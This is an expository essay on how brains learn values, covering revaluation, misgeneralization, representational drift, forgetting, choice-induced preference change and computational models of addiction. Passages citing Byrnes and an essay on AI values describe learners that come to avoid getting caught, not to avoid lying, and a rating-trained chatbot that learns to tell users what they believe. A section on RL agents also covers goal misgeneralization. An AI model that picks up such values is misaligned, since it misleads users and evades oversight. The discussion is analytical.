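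In both accounts, the brain needs to know which outcome is coming, and the current state of the body can change what that outcome is worth. They differ in how they explain the difference between the salt lever and the sugar-water lever. Dayan and Berridge emphasize the difference between responding to a cue and choosing an action, while Byrnes emphasizes the distance to the outcome. Cues that animals learned about only through other cues are harder to revalue than cues that came directly before a reward. This supports the distance explanation, because neither case involves a learned action. But Balleine and colleagues interpret the results with two actions to mean that cues close to the reward control the second action, and their experiments can't distinguish that explanation from distance alone.

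### Building a value from familiar parts

People often have to choose among things they have never tried and have no innate response to. In a 2013 study, *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens asked people to value new combinations of familiar foods. Participants could do this by imagining the new food and combining their memories of its components. Dayan and Berridge cite the study as evidence that the OFC and nearby prefrontal areas help value imagined foods.

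A simple way to combine the memories would be:

V(new food) = w₁V(first part) + w₂V(second part)

Suppose someone values strawberries at 6 and anchovies at 4, and estimates the value of eating them together as the average, 5. If the combination turns out to be worth −2, the mistake was assuming that a mixture is worth the average of its parts, and the original values for each food were still correct.

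Such an estimate relies on several things the person has learned. The values of the parts come from past meals, which the person may have eaten in a different bodily state. Someone who has eaten strawberries only when hungry may overestimate what a strawberry dessert will be worth after a large dinner, for the same reason that Lopez's third group kept pressing. The weights come from experience with other mixtures. The person also has to decide which familiar foods the new one resembles, and a poor choice can make the estimate wrong even if everything else is accurate.

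Rats seem to depend on resemblance too. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill repeated the test in which rats switch from hunger to thirst, but with more dilute sugar water. This time the rats favored the sugar water without having drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine obtained the same result with a dilute solution, and suggested that it tasted enough like plain water for the rats to use what they already knew about drinking when thirsty. If so, the rats had learned the value from the reward of drinking plain water as they grew up, and it happened to suit sugar water too. It did not come from an innate response to sugar water itself.

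### How far ahead innate circuits can judge

Innate circuits seem able to revalue an outcome that an animal has not yet experienced in its current state only if the outcome is close enough for them to receive a specific prediction of it, and only if they have evolved a rule for that outcome in that state.

Salt meets the second condition unusually well. Sodium shortage is common in wild animals and can kill them, so an animal that had to discover the value of salt by chance might die first. The response to its taste also reverses with need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt reduced dopamine activity in rats with normal sodium but caused larger peaks than sugar did in rats short of sodium. Many other innate responses depend on bodily need, though less dramatically. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food becoming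 more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth when we are cold.

Sugar water and food also meet this condition, because innate circuits respond to both according to thirst or hunger. The rats at the lever failed to adjust because the outcome was too far away. A new medicine fails the second condition even when it is in someone's hand. No innate rule links a given tablet to headache relief, so the person has to rely on experience with past tablets, the label or a doctor's advice.

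In these cases, every value that went into the estimate may have been tested against the reward signal, but the estimate itself has not. The first experience can correct it, but only if the estimate was high enough to make the animal or person try the outcome.

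## How learned values generalize wrongly

A learned value misgeneralizes when it fits every past reward but is wrong in a new situation. Suppose that every sweet berry a bird has eaten was both red and round. The bird now values such berries correctly, and eating more of them won't change that value. Then it finds a long red berry, which is worth eating only if sweetness goes with color rather than shape. The bird can't tell which from the berries it has eaten, so it may value the new one wrongly.

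### Why reward leaves the value open

If the striatum adds up weighted inputs, the value of a berry is:

V = w₁ × red + w₂ × round

Each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a sweet berry gives a reward of 1. Three birds could have these weights:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Value of a red, round berry | Error when it is sweet | Value of a red, long berry | Value of a green, round berry |
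|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 perfectly predict the reward from red, round berries. The learning rule changes a weight in proportion to the error, so a thousand more of these berries would not change the weights in any of the three birds.

Reward alone doesn't determine which weights the bird learns. While the two features always appear together and are equally active, each error changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A bird that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), but one that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2). Blocking is the extreme case, in which one cue already has all the value before the other appears. The weights also depend on how the cortex represents the berry. If it responds twice as strongly to color as to shape,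 a bird that starts at (0, 0) ends up with color supplying 0.8 of the value and shape 0.2.

A real berry also has a size, a smell and a bush it grew on. If these features always occur together, reward still supplies only one equation for all their weights.

### Credit for the wrong cause

Steven Byrnes makes the same argument about future AI systems built like brains. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), he points out that many value functions fit the whole history of reward but assign different values to anything new. One of his examples is that punishment for lying could equally teach a learner to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. He thinks the problem is worst for an intelligent learner, because intelligence consists largely of having new ideas. The value function has to evaluate each new idea by matching parts of it to old thoughts that have already been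 tested against reward.

In the berry example, the right feature is active when the reward arrives, but Byrnes also considers cases in which it isn't. If Tessa punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, he will later be nervous around Jessa instead of Tessa. Under the striatal rule, the input for Tessa was inactive during the punch, so its connection did not change. Peaceful meetings with Jessa could later reduce the misplaced fear, but they would teach him nothing about Tessa. If a learner has no concept that matches the true cause, the credit can only go to some other concept.

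Byrnes gives superstition as an everyday example of misplaced credit, but the best-known experiment on superstition only weakly supports this. In 1948, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Several birds developed odd routines, such as turning in circles, and Skinner concluded that each was repeating what it had happened to be doing when food arrived. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and watched the birds more closely. Most of the pigeons pecked as the food became due, whereas accidental rewards should have produced different habits in different birds.

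### Tokens treated as food

The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland had seen similar behavior in animals that earned food with tokens. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a raccoon that had to drop coins into a box. It could deposit one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had two, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box and pulled them out again, although this delayed its food. Pigs that carried wooden coins to a piggy bank worked eagerly at first, but over the following weeks they dropped the coins more and more often and pushed them along the ground with their snouts.

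Raccoons handle their food in this way and pigs root for theirs, so the animals seem to have treated the coins as food. They were correct to value the coins highly, because the coins did lead to food, but that value set off the wrong behavior.

Experiments on sign-tracking, in which an animal approaches or handles a cue for reward, mostly support this reading. The rats that nibbled the sugar lever in Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment were sign-tracking. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit a key before giving pigeons grain, but withheld the grain whenever a bird pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking on many trials and lost food as a result. If a bird pecks on 70 percent of trials, the light still comes before grain on the other 30 percent. That makes it a better sign of food than an unlit key, so the bird is right to value it. Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore reported in 1973 that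 pigeons pecked at a key for grain as if eating and at a key for water as if drinking. An innate response to an expected food or drink explains this better than a mistaken value does.

Learning still affects which animals respond in this way. *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared rats that approached a lever signaling food with rats that went to the food tray when the lever appeared. Both groups had learned what the lever meant. The dopamine response moved from the food to the lever only in the rats that approached the lever, and only their kind of learning depended on dopamine. The same pairings had apparently made the lever attractive in itself to these rats, while the others treated it only as a signal for food. Many of the rats came from lines bred for their reactions to a new environment, so part of the difference existed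 before training.

### Learning which option was better

A clearer error in learned value comes from experiments on choice. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, asked whether people learn how good an option is or how much better it is than its alternative. Participants chose between two symbols, each with its own chance of a small money reward, and saw what both symbols paid. A learner of absolute values would correct a separate estimate for each symbol. A learner of relative values would keep one number for the pair:

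δ = (reward of chosen option − reward of other option) − expected difference

Both learners come to choose the same symbols within the original pairs, so Klein and colleagues re-paired the symbols without warning. They looked at the first new choice, before people could learn from the new pairs.

| Original pairs, with chances of reward | New choice | Absolute learner prefers | Relative learner prefers | People preferred |
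|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.7 and B 0.5; C 0.5 and D 0.3 | A or C; B or D | A; B | Neither | Neither |
| E 0.7 and F 0.2; G 0.7 and H 0.5 | E or G | Neither | E | E |
| J 0.6 and K 0.1; L 0.8 and M 0.7 | J or L | L | J | J |

In the last row, people preferred J to L even though L paid more often (p = 0.0035, 21 participants), because J was better than its partner by 0.5 and L was better than its partner by only 0.1. The first two rows come from two other groups, of 30 and 24 people. In those groups, a model of relative learning assigned an average probability of 0.62 or 0.63 to each person's first new choice. The absolute model assigned 0.43 or 0.42, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance.

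Confusion after the sudden switch could explain why people had no preference in the first row, but not why they reliably preferred E or J. People also did not simply favor the symbols they had chosen most often before.

Klein and colleagues scanned the group of 24. Activity in the striatum rose when the chosen symbol was rewarded and fell when the other one was. A signal that updated two absolute values should have moved in the same direction whichever symbol was rewarded. People with a stronger response to relative value also relied on it more at the switch. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* reports similar evidence: a model of relative value explained activity in a network of prefrontal and striatal areas better than a model of absolute value did. However, brain scans of this kind are slow, and Klein and colleagues accept that theirs could have missed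 a brief signal for absolute value, so the brain may learn both kinds of value.

Rats make the same mistake. *Humans and Rats* (2026), a summary from INCIA, a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux, describes an experiment in which people worked for money and rats for food. Both species preferred the better option from a low-reward pair to the worse option from a high-reward pair, even when the second option was rewarded more often. The best model compared each outcome with the average reward in its pair. Klein and colleagues had tried a model of this type, but it predicted their participants' first new choices poorly, so the exact calculation probably varies with the task. *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats* also reports some differences between the species.

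### The case for relative values

Relative coding makes good use of a neuron's limited firing range. Suppose a cell can fire between 0 and 50 times a second. If it represents 0 to 10 points on one scale, the difference between 0 points and 1 point is only 5 spikes a second. Rescaling when 1 point is the most on offer raises the difference to 50, which noise is much less likely to hide. Standard learning algorithms have a related problem, in that they work better at some reward scales than at others. *Achieving Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Performance with Reward Range Normalization* proposes borrowing the human bias to solve it.

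Learned values can mislead people when they compare options from different scales. In *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri gave people some pairs of options with a 10-point prize and others with a 1-point prize. In each pair, one option won the prize 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. A 25 percent chance of 10 points is worth 2.5 points on average, and a 75 percent chance of 1 point is worth 0.75. Yet when people chose between these two, they picked the worse one more often than not. This mistake would follow if they counted each prize as a full win on its own scale, because the 10-point option would then be worth 0.25 and the 1-point option 0.75. People also made more of these errors after an easier learning task, which suggests that they weren't just confused.

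Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had already found both the benefit to learning and the irrational preferences. LNC2, the Paris laboratory behind this work, defends the shortcut of treating outcomes as wins and losses. It argues that the brain can't know what its next task will be, and that making present decisions faster and better compensates for errors that might come later.

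Relative coding may also help with avoidance. When someone avoids losing money, the outcome is 0, which gives an absolute learner nothing to reinforce. A relative learner can reinforce the avoidance because 0 is a gain compared with the expected loss. This could explain why people learn to avoid losses as efficiently as they learn to obtain rewards.

The defence is reasonable, but efficient coding does not make the later errors inevitable. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys also rescale to the range of juice on offer. Suppose juice A comes in amounts up to 2 drops and juice B in amounts up to 5. If the monkey compared only firing rates, it would treat 1 drop of A as equal to 2.5 drops of B. If the maximum for B rose to 10, it would treat 1 drop of A as equal to 5 drops of B, although its tastes had not changed. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*,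 the decision circuit corrects for the rescaling. That correction is probably harder when the options are symbols whose payoffs people have to learn, since the brain would need to remember the scale on which it learned each one.

People may also not rescale at all. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that they learn from the actual payoff plus an internal reward for reaching their goal, such as getting the better result. A win of 1 point then brings the same internal reward as a win of 10. Across three earlier data sets with 935 participants in total, this model explained choices about as well as rescaling did. In one of the sets, rescaling was the better model for 52 percent of participants and the internal reward model for 45 percent. If the internal reward model is right, people who receive the same payoffs can learn from different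 rewards because they have different goals.

### Artificial agents with the wrong goal

AI researchers call a related failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. It made this mistake less often when some of the training levels had the coin in other places. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem. It had learned to pursue the color, though pursuing the shape would have earned the same rewards in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*,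 studied training in which levels that reveal the mistake are rare. An agent that aims for a high average score can neglect those levels and still score well. Training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score was more robust in their simulated worlds, though it did not always work. The logic is the same as with the berries, except that an experimenter can move the coin on purpose, while an animal has to rely on the variety in its surroundings.

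### When the features come apart

An animal can learn which of two features predicts reward only if it encounters them separately and the reward depends on which one is present. Suppose sweetness goes with roundness, but a bird has put all the value on redness, with weights of 1 for redness and 0 for roundness. It eats a long red berry, which isn't sweet. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction error of −1 lowers the weight for redness to 0.5. The next round red berry is then better than expected, and the error of +0.5 raises both weights by 0.25, to 0.75 for redness and 0.25 for roundness. After the bird has eaten ten berries of each kind, alternating between them, redness contributes about 0.06 of the value of a round red berry and roundness about 0.94.

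The bird corrected its mistake because it ate the long red berry. If the only new berries had been round and green, it would have valued them at 0 and might never have tried them, as with other undervalued options.

Correction can also be slow even when the evidence is clear. People in Klein's experiments still saw the outcomes of both symbols after the switch, but their preference for E over G took up to ten trials to fade. In the scanned group, a slight preference remained in the second half of the new trials.

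Even then, experience favors whichever feature the reward follows, which may not be the intended one. If parents scold only the lies they discover, further experience teaches their child to avoid getting caught. *What Values May an AI Learn?* applies this reasoning to an imagined chatbot that learns from human ratings. Saying what is true and saying what the user believes get the same rating most of the time. When the user is mistaken, saying what the user believes gets a higher rating, so additional training strengthens the wrong value. An innate rule that rewards sweetness has the same limitation, since it can teach an animal to tell sweet berries from sour ones but not which sweet foods are nourishing.

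## How values change without new reward

A value can also go wrong for a berry that the bird knows well. Even if the bird eats no berries for a month, its brain keeps changing, and the value of the berry might change too. The cortex might represent the berry differently, the stored value might fade, or the bird's own choices might change the value. Changes in the cortex are well documented, but it is unclear whether they affect values. The evidence that values fade is mostly indirect, and the evidence that choices change values comes mainly from people's ratings of things like snacks and holidays.

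### When the cortex describes the same thing differently

If the striatum computes V = w·φ, a value depends on both the connection strengths, w, and the cortex's representation of the situation, φ. Suppose two cortical neurons connect to a striatal cell with strengths w = (1, 0). A berry at first activates only the first neuron, so φ is (1, 0) and V is 1. A month later, the same berry produces φ = (0.6, 0.8), and V falls to 0.6 although no connection in the striatum has changed. Values can also rise this way. A leaf represented by (0, 1) is worth 0, but it would be worth 0.6 if its representation shifted to (0.6, 0.8).

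Neuroscientists call this kind of shift representational drift. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed individual neurons for a month in an area that helps mice turn what they see into actions. Five mice ran through a virtual maze in which white walls meant a left turn at the end and black walls meant a right turn. The mice performed almost perfectly throughout, but the neurons' roles changed. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had matched some feature of the task was more likely to have lost or changed that match than to have kept it. Silencing the area reduced the mice's performance from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, which shows that they needed it for the task.

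Driscoll and colleagues also tested a fixed readout, which resembles a striatal cell whose connections never change. The readout got worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart but still did better than chance. Many neurons gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but fewer than 5 percent switched to the opposite preference. Much of the drift therefore did not affect the readout, just as a shift of φ from (1, 0) to (1, 0.8) leaves V at 1 when w is (1, 0).

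Drift was more thorough in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues trained a fixed readout to identify odors from the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, 2020; published in Nature in 2021). Its accuracy fell from 74 percent on the first day to 33 percent on day 32, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

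They also tested whether the pattern for an odor would drift less if the odor mattered to the mice. In a single session, five mice learned that one odor came with a foot shock. The pattern for that odor then drifted about as fast as the patterns for harmless odors, yet the mice kept retreating from the odor for the rest of the experiment. Their fear may not have depended on the piriform cortex, because the olfactory bulb, where responses to odors are stable for months, also sends signals directly to other areas that link smells with good and bad outcomes.

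Frequent experience slowed the drift, even without reward. Schoonover and colleagues measured drift as the angle between the old and new patterns, where 90 degrees means that the two no longer resemble each other. Responses to odors that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odors. In mice whose daily exposure had stopped, responses to familiar odors drifted by 1.0 degree a day.

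If φ starts at (1, 0) and turns by one degree a day, V falls from 1 to 0.9998 on the first day. Regular rewards could easily correct such small errors, but after 53 days without a reward, V is about 0.6. Driscoll and colleagues similarly suggest that an animal could lose associations it doesn't practice, because the readout would not keep up with the drift.

Reward can restore the value without restoring the old connections. Suppose the bird eats the berry repeatedly while φ is (0.6, 0.8). The prediction errors bring V back to 1 by changing w from (1, 0) to (1.24, 0.32). If the cortex later returned to its original pattern, the bird would value the berry at 1.24. The leaf, whose pattern is (0, 1), now has a value of 0.32, although the bird has never eaten it.

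### Stable signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

Drift varies between brain areas and between stimuli in the same area. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes recordings from mouse visual cortex in which responses to moving stripes were stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably.

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), which is more closely involved in value, appears to be fairly stable. Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024), in *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*, imaged OFC neurons in mice choosing between juices and followed individual cells for up to 40 weeks. They compared each cell's activity between sessions and concluded that the circuit stays stable. Namboodiri, Otis and colleagues (2019), in *Single-cell activity tracking reveals that orbitofrontal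 neurons acquire and maintain a long-term memory*, found that OFC neurons in mice kept responding to a reward cue after the reward stopped. This is good evidence for a stable memory, but not for a stable current value, because the cue no longer predicted the reward.

Recent work has not settled how far this stability extends. *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning* (2026) tracked two types of cortical neuron over five days of learning. The type that connects to the striatum and other parts of the cortex kept stable responses, while the other reorganized. Five days is too short to rule out the slower drift seen in the maze and odor experiments. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning* (2026) reports that individual OFC neurons in rats changed what they responded to when the task's rule changed, so a code that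 is stable in one task may not stay the same in another. Knoll et al. (2026) write in a conference abstract, *Behavioral perturbations of tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex*, that it is still unclear whether OFC neurons in rats encode value the same way across days and tasks.

None of these studies shows that drift changed a value. Convincing evidence would require recording the cortical neurons that send input to the striatum and finding that an animal's preference changed along with their activity, without any reward in between. The long-lasting values in the monkey caudate suggest that drift has little effect on values for familiar objects, or that the brain compensates for it.

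### When stored values fade

A value could also change because the connections themselves weaken. Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, simulated a learner whose values all shrink by a small fraction, d, at every time step:

V ← (1 − d)V

In a simple example, a cue always comes before juice worth 1, α is 0.5, and d is 0.01. Each drop of juice raises the cue's value, which then fades until the next drop. Eventually, the gain from each drop equals the loss between drops.

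| Time steps between drops | Value just before the juice | Error as the juice arrives | Value just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The animal never fully expects the juice, however long the training lasts. Each reward restores part of the lost value, but the animal undervalues cues it seldom meets, even perfectly reliable ones. Repeated experience is therefore no longer guaranteed to make a learned value correct.

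Kato and Morita think forgetting could still be useful. Their simulated animal had to pass through a row of places to reach a reward, choosing at each step whether to go on or stay. Without forgetting or discounting, the animal first learned to reach the reward quickly and then slowed down. Staying only delayed the reward, so the value of staying gradually rose to nearly the value of going. With forgetting, the value of staying faded because the animal rarely stayed, while new prediction errors kept renewing the value of going.

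The model also explains why drugs that block dopamine slow down trained animals, which is puzzling if dopamine signals only prediction errors, since trained animals make few of them. When Kato and Morita blocked the error signal after 250 trials, the learner without forgetting barely changed, but the learner with forgetting slowed sharply because nothing renewed its values. They also used the model to reproduce an experiment in which rats could climb a barrier for a large reward or take a small one with no barrier. After losing dopamine, the rats switched to the small reward, but not if the experimenters removed the barrier. In the model, the barrier adds a step before the large reward, and values further from a reward fade more when the error signal is weak. The model did not reproduce the rats' later recovery of speed.

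These successes don't show that the brain forgets values in this way. Persistent errors could also explain why dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, but Priestley and Akam's model explains those ramps without forgetting. Kato and Morita cite studies in which models with forgetting may fit the choices of people, monkeys and rats better than models without it. But when the values of unchosen options fade, a learner sticks with its recent choices, and a simple tendency to repeat actions would have the same effect.

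Rapid forgetting also can't apply to every memory store in the brain. The associations that guide monkeys' gaze can last more than 100 days. To keep even half its strength that long, a connection could lose no more than about 0.7 percent a day. Values that change quickly, such as those in the head of the caudate, are better candidates for rapid fading.

An animal might also relearn a faded value faster than it first learned it, if some memory of the association survives elsewhere. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) describes animals that relearned a link between a cue and a reward after extinction. Relearning was slower when the experimenters suppressed the OFC for five seconds after each reward. Extinction differs from fading, but the OFC might help animals relearn after either.

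Fading could correct mistakes that new reward can't. Suppose the dog still values staying in the shock box at −10, while jumping costs only −0.1. If the value of staying lost 1 percent at every time step, it would reach −0.1 after about 460 steps, and the dog might then stay and discover that the shock is off. But such fading would be dangerous, because the fear would shrink just as fast if the shock were still on. Dogs have kept jumping for hundreds of trials, which suggests that strong fears fade much more slowly than this, if at all.

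### When choosing changes a preference

Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that choosing between two items changes how much people like them. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise and that of the rejected item tends to fall, even though nobody has tried either in the meantime. The traditional explanation is that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, so people reduce the discomfort by deciding that they didn't want it much anyway.

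In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this experiment can produce the same result even when preferences don't change. Suppose someone likes one snack at 6 and another at 4, but small errors in the first ratings put both at 5. The person then chooses the snack they like more. If the second ratings are accurate, the chosen snack rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4. Averaging across people doesn't remove this effect, because people usually choose the snack they really prefer, even when their first ratings don't show the preference.

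A suitable control is to have some people rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice can't have influenced the ratings, so any gap that opens between the items they later choose and those they reject must come from noise. Chen and Risen found such a gap. Evidence for an effect of choice is therefore convincing only if the gap is larger in people who choose after the first rating and before the second.

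Also in 2010, Keise Izuma and colleagues controlled for this problem in a brain-imaging experiment. They found that choosing between foods still changed people's ratings, and that activity in the striatum changed in line with the new preferences. In the same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by leading people to believe they were choosing between hidden holiday destinations, so that the choice couldn't reveal a preference. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also found an effect of choice across experiments designed to exclude the noise explanation.

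Choice is therefore the best supported of these ways for a value to change without new reward, at least in people, but how it changes values is less clear. In a 2019 study, Katharina Voigt and colleagues found that brain activity and eye movements during a hard decision predicted how preferences would change, which suggests that the change begins before the choice is complete. The changes affected later choices only if people remembered their earlier decision. People may be inferring the value, using their memory of choosing a snack as evidence that they like it. This explanation fits the result at least as well as a change in a cached value does.

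Later reward can correct only part of the change. Suppose two snacks are both worth 5, but after choosing one, a person values it at 5.3 and the other at 4.7. Eating the chosen snack brings its value back toward 5. That is still above 4.7, so the person has no reason to try the rejected snack, and its value stays too low. This does no harm while the snacks are equally good, but if the rejected one later improves to 6, the person may not find out.

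## How drugs, stimulation and loopholes exploit the system

Cocaine and saccharin can both give an animal a strong new preference, but in different ways. Cocaine raises dopamine in the striatum directly, so connections change as though something had gone better than expected, regardless of what the innate circuits have signaled. Saccharin works through the innate circuits, which issue primary reward for its sweet taste. The brain correctly learns that saccharin brings that reward, but saccharin lacks the calories that usually come with sweetness.

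Cocaine makes learned value diverge from primary reward. Saccharin's learned value closely matches its primary reward, but that reward no longer matches what the body needs. More experience of primary reward could in principle correct the error with cocaine, but it only reinforces the error with saccharin. Most drugs involve both errors, because they also feel good.

### A surge that expectation cannot cancel

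Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modeled the first route by adding one term, D, to the prediction error. D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes chemically:

δ = max(γ[r + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

Max means the larger of the two quantities. (Redish also discounts the reward r, not just V(next), by an amount that depends on the delay.) If the drug is better than expected, the surge D adds to the ordinary error. If it is worse than expected, the ordinary error is negative and drops out, leaving D. The error after a dose is therefore never less than D, however much the animal expected.

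When D is 0, the equation as printed turns every negative error into 0, so a disappointing outcome could never lower a value. This means the equation doesn't quite reduce to ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, although Redish writes that it does. It makes sense only if it applies to drug doses and the ordinary formula applies to everything else.

Suppose the drug also gives an ordinary reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, γ is 1, α is 0.1 and D is 0.5. The middle column below adds D to the ordinary error, so a high enough expectation can cancel D. The last column follows Redish's equation.

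| Doses | Value with no surge | Value if expectation can cancel the surge | Value in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

In Redish's model, the drug's learned value passes 1 at the eleventh dose, and every later dose adds exactly 0.05. The value grows without limit because Redish assumes that expectation can't cancel the dopamine surge. If expectation could cancel it, the surge would only make the drug seem 50% better than it is.

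The model explains how casual use could turn into compulsive use without any change in the drug's effect. Early on, the ordinary reward accounts for most of the drug's learned value, but the surge gradually comes to account for more of it. In Redish's simulations, a larger alternative reward still drew the learner away from the drug, but less so after many doses. Raising the cost also reduced drug taking less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. This fits evidence that people choose less cocaine when they can have money instead, and that treatment programs offering vouchers for abstinence partly work. An older economic theory, which treats addicts as maximizing their own long-term satisfaction, predicts that drug use will respond to price about as much as other consumption does.

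The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in experienced users, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas an expected natural reward causes a burst only at the cue. Phillips and colleagues had found both bursts in rats that had learned a signal for cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, describes the evidence in people as less clear.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit. He tried a version in which each dose made dopamine 1 percent less effective, and the values stayed finite. In the example, the guaranteed increases would then add up to about 5.

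Like other cached values in TD learning, the drug's value would not fall just because the learner stopped taking the drug. A learner with a value of 5.48 would have to seek the drug 17 times and find none before the value fell below 1. Redish accepts that extinction is more complicated. Dopamine neurons' firing drops much less when an expected reward is missing than it rises when a reward is unexpected, and extinguished responses often come back.

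### Blocking with cocaine

If every dose of cocaine produces a positive prediction error, an animal should keep learning about new cues for the drug even when an old cue already predicts it. Redish therefore predicted that cocaine would never show blocking. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in rats in 2007 that a cue for cocaine did block learning about a second cue. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) conclude that Redish's prediction was wrong.

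The result is stronger evidence against the max in the equation than against the surge. In the middle column of the table, the first cue's value rises to 1.5 and the error falls to zero, so a second cue would gain no value. The version in that column also agrees with the laser experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which artificial dopamine made rats learn about a redundant cue. The laser was new when the second cue appeared, so the rats' expectations had not yet risen to cancel its effect, whereas the cocaine surge had been present from the start.

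Nicotine may be a partial exception. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes a test in 134 rats that received either food or nicotine, with one cue for ten daily sessions and a second cue added for four more. As the title indicates, blocking was absent in a subgroup of high responders. Because this result comes from a subgroup and involves a different drug, it isn't enough to support a model that rules out blocking altogether.

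Dezfouli and colleagues kept Redish's surge but subtracted a moving baseline, ρ (rho):

δ = max(r + V(next) − V(now) + D, D) − ρ

The baseline, ρ, is the recent average reward plus an extra amount that each drug dose raises slightly and each natural reward lowers. The smallest possible error after a dose is now D − ρ. Once ρ reaches 0.5 in the example, a fully expected dose produces no learning. If ρ rises further, the drug's value starts to fall, as it did in the simulation after long use. The model also predicts blocking.

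The baseline also affects everything else the animal learns. With ρ at 0.6, an unexpected morsel of food worth 0.4 produces an error of −0.2, so the animal learns that the food is bad even though its innate circuits issue the same reward as before. Dezfouli and colleagues cite reports that people addicted to cocaine respond less to money, and that the threshold for reward rose in rats with long access to cocaine but not in rats with limited access. In Redish's original model, the drug does not affect learning about natural rewards.

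*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) proposes a further revision to try to explain why people take drugs they say they don't value. In this model, decisions form a hierarchy, from abstract plans at the top to habits at the bottom. Each level learns partly from the value one level up, and the drug distorts that signal as it passes down. Suppose someone values the drug at −1 at the top, and the value at each lower level settles 0.5 higher than at the level before. Three levels down, the value is +0.5, so habit favors taking the drug even though the abstract plan is to avoid it.

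Redish also moved away from explaining addiction by a single cause. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as a decision system performing badly, which can happen in more than one way. Gambling is a good reason for this change, because a slot machine puts no chemical into the brain. If gambling can become an addiction through similar learning, as *Disordered gambling* suggests, a chemical surge can't be necessary.

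### When wanting grows without new learning

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a rival explanation called incentive sensitization in 1993. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems overreact to drug cues. The cues then trigger more "wanting", a pull toward the drug that can grow even when the person likes the drug no more than before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* calls this pull incentive salience and treats it as a combination of what the animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets the cue again.

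One version of the model multiplies a cue's learned value by κ, the factor for the animal's current state. If a cue has a learned value of 1 and sensitization raises κ from 1 to 3, the cue attracts the animal three times as strongly, although its learned value is still 1. Redish's model can produce the same increase only by raising the learned value itself to 3 over repeated doses.

Redish sees less conflict between the two accounts than this suggests. He argues that incentive salience corresponds to the value of a situation the animal could reach, and that sensitization could enter his model as a surge that grows with experience. But a growing surge would still have to act through learning. The two accounts differ most when the brain's state changes between encounters with a cue, with no dose in between. Rats were attracted to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state,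 which shows that a cue's attraction can jump when the brain's state changes, though no drug of abuse was involved.

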